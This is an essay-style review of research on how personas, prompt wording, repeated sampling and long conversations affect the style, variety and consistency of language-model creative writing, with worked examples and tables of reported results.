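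Researchers have tested expert roles much more, but mainly on questions with correct answers. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave nine open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. They tried 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role did significantly better than a prompt with no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't.

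Choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy a lot, but the team's methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing one at random. The apparent gain may be mostly luck, because when 162 roles answer a question with four options, at least one is likely to get it right.

*Principled Personas* (2025), a later check, found slightly more favourable results for expert personas, which often improved performance or left it unchanged and occasionally harmed it. But irrelevant details such as names or colours frequently made performance worse, even in the largest models. Giving an expert persona an invented biography may therefore hurt performance.

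None of this measures taste. A role could affect which of many acceptable openings a model picks for a story, even though it can't change the correct answer to a factual question. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and compared the results with those from 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Answers to questions of fact and opinion varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, so personas have an effect beyond the usual sensitivity to wording.

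One test comes closer to taste by describing the audience instead of the artist. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) had four models judge pairs of captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest, where the correct answer was the caption the contest's audience had ranked higher. It tried nine personas meant to represent that audience. A prompt describing a female lawyer gave the best result, 76.5 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for no persona. This is a small gain for the best of nine attempts, and it's hard to see why being a lawyer would help in judging humour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o with explanations of the humour worked far better, and that version outperformed the best human expert.

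Few studies have tested with readers whether a persona improves a piece of writing or design. In a simple experiment, a model could write the same fifty stories with and without "You are an award-winning novelist", and readers could choose between them blind. A third set, written with a few words about the prose the user wants instead of the persona, would show whether the persona helps more than a short description.

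### How much a biography predicts

A character's biography helps only if it predicts what the user wants. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how well facts about people predict their opinions of texts. They used ten collections of posts and emails that many people had rated for qualities such as politeness, irony or offensiveness. The facts about the raters included age and gender and, in some collections, attitudes and habits. These facts explained at most 10.6 percent of the variation in any collection's ratings, but similar facts explained 72 percent of the variation in how Americans said they voted for president in 2012.

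When Hu and Collier put the facts in a model's prompt, its predictions of individual ratings improved slightly on average but got worse for some models. The Llama 2 models reacted to the personas more strongly than Hu and Collier thought justified. On survey questions, the prompts worked better when the facts were more closely related to people's real answers.

These are ratings and survey answers, which are very different from prose, but the same reasoning applies. If age, gender and opinions predict so little about whether someone finds an email polite, thirty years on a trawler may predict little about how a cook uses commas. The model will still produce an answer, and it has to base it on the stereotype. Stating the preference directly ("short sentences, no garnish") avoids the guess but loses the linked choices that made the persona attractive.

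More detail doesn't seem to help much either. Kambhatla and colleagues took 100 creative-writing requests and 100 detailed personas, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", then shortened each persona to its first phrase, "a PR manager". The table shows how much a compression program shrank the resulting texts. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower number means more variety. The figure for the human answers was 2.51.

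| Model | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona | No persona, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.29 |

The short personas did almost as well as the detailed ones. For Llama, limiting length helped more than either, though longer texts tend to score worse on such measures anyway. With personas, Llama also repeated more long phrases across answers, while DeepSeek repeated fewer. One possible reason for the increase is that a model given a persona tends to state its role, so phrases like "As a PR manager" recur whatever the request.

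The answers written with a short persona and with its detailed version were also very similar in meaning, especially when the request was long. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that a detailed request overrides the persona, but this comparison shows only that it overrides the persona's extra detail. Either way, adding biographical detail to a persona probably helps less when the request is already detailed.

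### Many characters at once

Most recent research on personas in creative work uses many personas to get different ideas out of a model, and it measures variety more often than quality.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, had a model invent ten personas from randomly combined traits, including cultural background, way of thinking and taste in books. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots as each persona, all about an adventure on another planet. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 100, 30 plots written with no persona averaged 91.0, plots by the same persona 87.4, and plots by different personas 82.9.

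The comparison with no persona doesn't isolate the persona's effect, because those plots came from the older GPT-4 in 30 separate requests, while each character's plots came from a single request for a list. Zhang and colleagues found with jokes that just asking for a list can make a model's answers much more varied. The difference between the characters is better evidence, since all their plots came from the same model and the same kind of request.

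The most distinctive character was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. In his story, explorers learn to talk to aliens through "inflatable balloon animals". The least distinctive was Elena from North America, an entrepreneurial reader of graphic novels. Wan and Kalman suggest that Elena's background may be too similar to most of the model's training data, and that less common cultural perspectives may make characters more distinctive. Choosing personas on that basis would be risky, because a model is most likely to rely on stereotypes when a background is unfamiliar. Ten characters are also too few to separate the effects of each trait, and the balloon animals seem to reflect Carlos's love of comedy more than his Caribbean background.

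The team then gave some of these plots to people writing short stories. An earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser had found that writers who received AI plot ideas produced stories more like one another's, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. With plots from the ten characters, similarity fell slightly, by 0.49 and 0.36 points. Neither drop was statistically significant in a sample of 97 stories, but the margin of error, about one point either way, rules out increases as large as the earlier ones. The new experiment had no group that received plots from a single prompt, so other differences between the two experiments could explain some of the contrast. Nobody rated the stories for quality.

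Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared models' variety with people's:

ρ = (1 − average similarity of two model outputs) / (1 − average similarity of two human outputs)

A score of 1 means that a model's outputs are as varied as people's. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote very short stories, slogans for a smartphone and unusual uses for everyday objects, and all three scored below 1 on every task. GPT-5.4's slogans scored 0.18. Based on the published figures, pairs of its slogans had an average similarity of about 0.93, compared with 0.60 for pairs written by people.

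The same models then wrote as 32 different personalities, one for each combination of high and low scores on five traits that psychologists commonly use, such as extraversion. Variety rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. GPT-5.4's slogans scored 0.93 for variety and Claude's scored 0.96, so both were almost as varied as people's. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, also increased variety. Azad and Baten didn't judge the quality of the new slogans. It's also possible that 32 different instructions of another kind would have had a similar effect.

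Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, checked whether the variety lowered the quality of the answers. They asked Gemma 4 for unusual uses of objects such as a tin can, and a second model scored the answers. In one condition, they took five personas at random from an existing collection. In another, a model repeatedly rewrote personas to make them less alike, and the team chose the five that differed most from one another.

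| Prompt | Variety | Creativity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Five random personas | 1.54 | 2.96 | 4.28 |
| Five rewritten personas | 2.53 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| Rewritten personas and a prompt asking for creativity | 6.11 | 3.39 | 3.38 |

The rewritten personas increased variety by 79 percent and reduced usefulness by 5 percent. A prompt that directly asked for creativity had a larger effect, even without personas. The reported gains imply that its answers scored about 5.2 for variety and 3.2 for creativity, but they were much less useful. Personas seem to reduce usefulness less, and the two methods work together.

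Moon and colleagues chose the personas without looking at the task, so none of the five had any special knowledge of tin cans. Their differences from one another were what mattered. This supports using personas to get a range of options, which is almost the opposite of asking for the work of one particular kind of artist. Someone still has to use taste to choose among the results.

The choice of persona can affect how funny a model's jokes are. In *HumorGen* (2026), six comic personas wrote jokes for 1,200 prompts, and a judge compared the jokes in pairs. The "Neurotic" persona won most often, in 63.4 percent of its match-ups. The "Wordsmith" came last, but even its jokes sometimes placed in the top three. A user who always asked for the Neurotic would therefore get better jokes on average but miss some of the best ones. The study compared the personas only with one another, so it doesn't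 show whether any of them is funnier than the model without a persona.

### Ready-made personalities

ChatGPT and Claude also offer presets for people who don't want to write their own persona. ChatGPT's have included personalities called Friendly, Nerdy and Cynical, and Claude's have included styles called Formal and Concise. "Concise" amounts to a one-word style guide, and a user can easily check whether it worked. "Cynical" describes a kind of person, so it raises the same questions as the trawler cook, including whether the model will stay in character through a long conversation.

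The company writes the instructions behind each preset, so everyone who picks Nerdy starts from the same ones. A preset may get a user away from the default style but give her the same alternative as many other people. Independent tests of the presets seem to be as scarce as reader tests of personas in general. Azad and Baten's method would work well here. Researchers could collect many answers under each preset and compare their variety with that of answers by people who consider themselves nerdy or cynical.

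## Rewording, repetition and length: how consistent the style is

A prompt that produces the right voice once may not do it again. When the person writing about the railway station gets the plain, bleak prose she wanted, she can test her prompt in four ways: reword it without changing its meaning, run it again unchanged, change the subject, or let the story or conversation grow long. The first three tests show how much the style varies between separate pieces, and the fourth shows whether it changes within a single piece or conversation.

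### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a program gives each text a score from 0 to 100 for closeness to the target style. She tries several wordings on several subjects and runs each combination many times. The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) then splits into four parts:

total = wording + subject + (wording × subject) + sampling

The wording × subject interaction term covers wordings that suit one subject better than another. Sampling is the variation between runs of the same prompt, which occurs because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

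Here is an example with invented numbers. Each cell gives the average score over many runs.

| Wording | Station | Wedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use plain, bleak prose" | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| "Keep the prose bleak and plain" | 76 | 48 | 62 |
| Average | 78 | 54 | 66 |

The averages for the two wordings are each 4 points from the overall mean of 66, which gives a variance of 16. The averages for the two subjects are each 12 points from the mean, which gives a variance of 144. If the effects added up, the top left cell would be 66 + 4 + 12 = 82. It is 80, and each of the other cells is also off by 2, so the interaction has a variance of 4. Suppose also that repeated runs of one prompt have a standard deviation of 6, or a variance of 36.

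| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 16 | 8% |
| Subject | 144 | 72% |
| Wording × subject | 4 | 2% |
| Sampling | 36 | 18% |
| Total | 200 | 100% |

In this case, she would gain little by polishing the wording. The request fails mainly on weddings, so an example about a cheerful event would probably help more. She could also easily choose the worse wording. The two wordings are 4 points apart on the station, but the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 8.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worse wording would score higher in a single comparison about a third of the time. Averaging ten runs of each would cut that to 7 percent.

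Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured a similar breakdown. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for creative uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on every model. A program scored the ideas for originality.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
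|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% (the remainder) |
| Sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt accounted for 36 percent of the variation in originality, but most of that probably comes from what the prompts asked for rather than how they were worded. Some of the ten prompts changed the request, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas or that it was "the most creative person on the planet". Four others only paraphrased the basic prompt, reordered it, added a formatting rule or introduced typing errors, and originality stayed about the same.

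The sampling share probably understates how much luck matters to someone who wants a single story. Haase and colleagues scored each response by the mean score of its ideas, about 48 on average, which evens out much of the luck. They also used only one object, so their breakdown doesn't measure the effect of subject. A full breakdown for prose style still seems to be missing, though one with ten equivalent wordings, ten subjects and ten runs of each combination would need only 1,000 short texts per model.

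### Rewording the request

Prompt sensitivity became well known through tests with correct answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that contained examples, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. A format's results on one model were also a poor guide to its results on another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes the problem as well documented, and cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

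Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of this on rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, but 12 results with so small a standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart. It probably means 1.7.)

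Some sensitivity remained, though. When people checked a sample of the answers, the verdict varied across the 12 templates for 27 percent of the questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found that paraphrasing the questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. However, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four newer models on 262 paraphrased dilemmas and found no reliable change in their choices.

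None of this work measured style. A judge that scores only whether an answer is right ignores the differences a person concerned with style would notice. Hua and colleagues observed that different templates led models to phrase the same answer differently, and they rightly didn't count that as an error. But if rewording a request turns a plain sentence in the answer into a chatty one, that is a failure of style even though the meaning hasn't changed.

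There is some reason to expect that rewording a request will change the style of the output, because the request is also a sample of prose. "Could you maybe do something a bit bleak?" and "Write bleak prose" ask for much the same thing in different registers, and in the Bayesian picture everything in the prompt is evidence about the style to come. The few results on creative work suggest that the effect is usually small. Haase and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt had little effect on originality, and for most of the models that imitated Amazon reviewers, a detailed prompt did about as well as a simple one. A user who dislikes one result should probably run the same prompt a few more times before rewriting it.

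### Running it again

Repeated runs can also be too similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as those for stories, slogans and ideas. They chose 100 and ran each one 50 times on more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They compared the embeddings of the answers on a scale where identical texts score 1.

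Answers by the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 percent of the requests. Answers by different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto for a social media page about success, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A sampling method designed to increase variety reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61 percent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

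The paper compared these figures with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. That is a weak comparison, because a slogan for phone cases and a paragraph about oxygen would look unrelated even if one person had written both. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since the rate that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times as high.

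Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 81 percent of the 750 answers included a river. To describe this kind of concentration, they used the effective number of ideas:

N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of idea i, and N equals 3 when three ideas are equally common. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river, and N was 1.86. If two people each received one of those answers at random, both would get a river about 72 percent of the time.

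*Artificial Hivemind* is best known for a picture of answers to this request, in which time is either a river or a weaver. The re-examination found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with the weaver in only 3 percent of the answers from the original team's models that it could check. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects it tried. (Another version of the original paper is more cautious than the wording its critics quote, and describes "two visually prominent regions" in a simplified plot.)

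Neither team knows how often people would choose a river as a metaphor for time. The metaphor is one of the oldest, so some of the concentration may reflect human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but dropped the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

These scores mostly reflect meaning, which can vary while the style stays the same, as in the Verbalized Sampling stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) examines style more directly. It compares how people, base models and further-trained models continue the same stories, and reports that the further training narrows variation in style as well as in theme and emotion.

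### Asking for variety, and judging it

A prompt can increase variety somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for originality. The most effective began, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés." With this prompt, one measure of the spread of the answers' embeddings more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. That drop is hard to interpret because the proportion of answers the model couldn't classify roughly doubled. This prompt may have varied the wording of familiar ideas, which would still be useful to someone who supplies her own ideas.

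*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found even less effect from a general instruction. Answers scored 0.503 for variability when the system prompt called for "imaginative, outside-the-box thinking" and 0.492 when it called for answers that were "unoriginal, bland, and soulless". Both scores were far below the human level.

Choosing the best of many answers requires a judge with taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed. The team then compared the averages with scores from language models, including models built to predict human preferences. The scores matched the averages less closely when the answers were similar in quality and when people disagreed about them.

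Some of that fall is arithmetic. If every answer in a group has nearly the same average rating, there is little variation to predict, so even a good judge's scores will correlate poorly with the averages. The same happens where people disagree, since mixed ratings tend to average near the middle. The result still matters for style, because choices between two good pieces often involve close or mixed ratings. A judge that gives each piece a single score can't represent both a reader who prefers the river and one who is tired of it.

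### How a style fades in conversation

The requested style may fade over a long conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, for example one to answer in French and the other to sound joyful. At each point in the conversation, the team replaced the latest message with a test question and had a program check whether the answer still followed the instruction.

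Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages.

Li and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from a loss of attention to the system prompt. Language models weigh earlier tokens much as StyleAligned's image model weighs regions of a picture. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the team tracked the system prompt's share of the attention weight in one part of the network. The share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote an answer but dropped sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen smoothly. The team showed that the drop and the drift happen together, but not that one causes the other.

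In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) found the same pattern in models that speak. They asked five models to keep up an emotion, accent, volume or speed for a whole conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the share of answers that sounded sad was on average 65 percentage points lower over the next three turns than in the first. In another model, the share of attention on an instruction to speak slowly fell from 8.6 percent in the first turn to 1.7, 0.9 and 0.6 percent in the next three.

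Happy and neutral tones and North American accents lasted much better, and these were mostly the models' defaults. A style that matches the default may seem stable only because the model would use it anyway. A test for drift is therefore more informative if it uses a style that the model doesn't produce unasked.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 100 rounds, longer than nearly all real conversations. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for practical things, such as recipes and travel plans, in the other half. A judge model scored how well the answers kept the character's style and knowledge, and whether they stayed in character.

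All three scores fell, and fell further in the practical conversations. The characters' answers to personality questions also became more like those of the same model with no persona. The conversations were well within the length the models could process, so the models still had the instruction.

The difference between interviews and recipes suggests that length isn't the only cause. An interview keeps producing text in HAL's voice, while a request for shortbread produces mostly ordinary instructions, and each such answer becomes evidence for the default style. To separate this explanation from the attention account, researchers could keep the conversation the same length but rewrite all the model's earlier answers in the target style. If the style still faded, lost attention would be the better explanation.

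The fading also had an advantage. Models with a persona at first answered general requests worse than models without one, but in the interviews this gap closed as the persona weakened. A user may therefore not mind when HAL's shortbread recipe turns into a normal one.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift usually settles at a certain level. In one test, three models had to keep to three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user made increasingly contrary requests, such as "make it more conversational". The team measured drift as the divergence D between a model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, then fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

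Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and D settles at −a/b. For example, if a were 6 and b were −0.3, D would settle at 20. In the team's simulated customer conversations, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it by 14 percent, to 17.6, although drift sometimes resumed afterwards.

A negative b is weak evidence for a force that pulls the model back, because random variation alone can produce it: an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. GPT-4.1 is also an odd standard for style, since a model could stay perfectly formal and still diverge from GPT-4.1's formal style. In the bullet-point test, a model that becomes more conversational is following the user's most recent request.

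The results are compatible with those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, because a style that falls back to the default must also level off at some point. Once HAL sounds like an ordinary assistant, little of the requested style remains to fade. A steady level is desirable only if it is close to the requested style.

### Long stories

Research on long fiction has concentrated on plot. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions increased roughly in proportion to length, so the number per page stayed about the same. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer errors relative to length at 12,000 words than at 3,000, possibly because a few errors were spread over more text. Neither result shows whether the style stays consistent throughout a story.

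*POLARIS* (2026) reports that LongWriter-Zero, a model built for long texts, repeated itself more as its output grew longer. A judge also penalised it 15.9 points for drift and padding, compared with 2.8 for the paper's own model. A long story can therefore wander from its subject and repeat itself at the same time.

Any test of style in long fiction needs human stories for comparison. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found that human texts can also change significantly in style from one part to the next. An opening that describes a station and a later chapter full of dialogue shouldn't have the same sentence lengths, so a score that never changed would also be suspicious.

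### Drift and sameness

Sameness, unlike drift, means that separate pieces are too alike, and it can happen even when every piece matches the requested style. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user asks for ten bleak station stories in one conversation.

| Result | Style score, first story | Style score, tenth story | Stories with a man counting coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 80 | 45 | 1 |
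| Sameness | 80 | 80 | 9 |
| What she wanted | 80 | 80 | 1 |

Pieces can get high style scores and still be too much alike, so a test also has to measure how much they differ in everything the user left open. Drift can also make pieces alike, because conversations that begin in very different voices may all end in the same default voice.

To reduce drift, Li and colleagues tried inserting the system prompt again before the user's messages. This worked particularly well late in the conversation but used up space in the context window. They also tried split-softmax, a method that directly increases the model's attention to the system prompt. It changes the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, but it requires access to the model's internal calculations.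 Stronger versions of both methods also lowered scores on a general knowledge test.

Lin and colleagues found that a speaking model's style faded less when they asked it to recall its style instruction. The models could usually state the instruction even after they stopped following it, so they hadn't forgotten it. Putting the instruction in the system prompt worked worse than putting it in the user's message, although system prompts are meant for lasting instructions. The team also built a comparison system that gave the instruction to a separate speech program at every turn, and it lost no more than 3 points on emotions. The different design may explain part of that result, but the result fits the other evidence that reminders help.

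A writer could also start a new conversation with the full request for each story. This avoids drift from one story to the next, but every story then begins from the same prompt, which is how Jiang and colleagues got so many similar answers.

Reminders may also make outputs more alike if they repeat things that should vary. In the experiment with plastic bottles, a rule against titles and colons worked almost perfectly, but the models then converged on identical phrases, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points. For the station stories, a reminder such as "short sentences, no similes" doesn't restrict what happens, whereas pasting in the original exemplar before every story would also repeat the lamp and the coins. She could instead keep the rules fixed and give each story a new fact to start from, such as a cancelled train or a locked waiting room. None of these experiments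 tested that combination on prose, and a fair test would have to measure both the style score and how often the stories repeat details such as a man counting coins.
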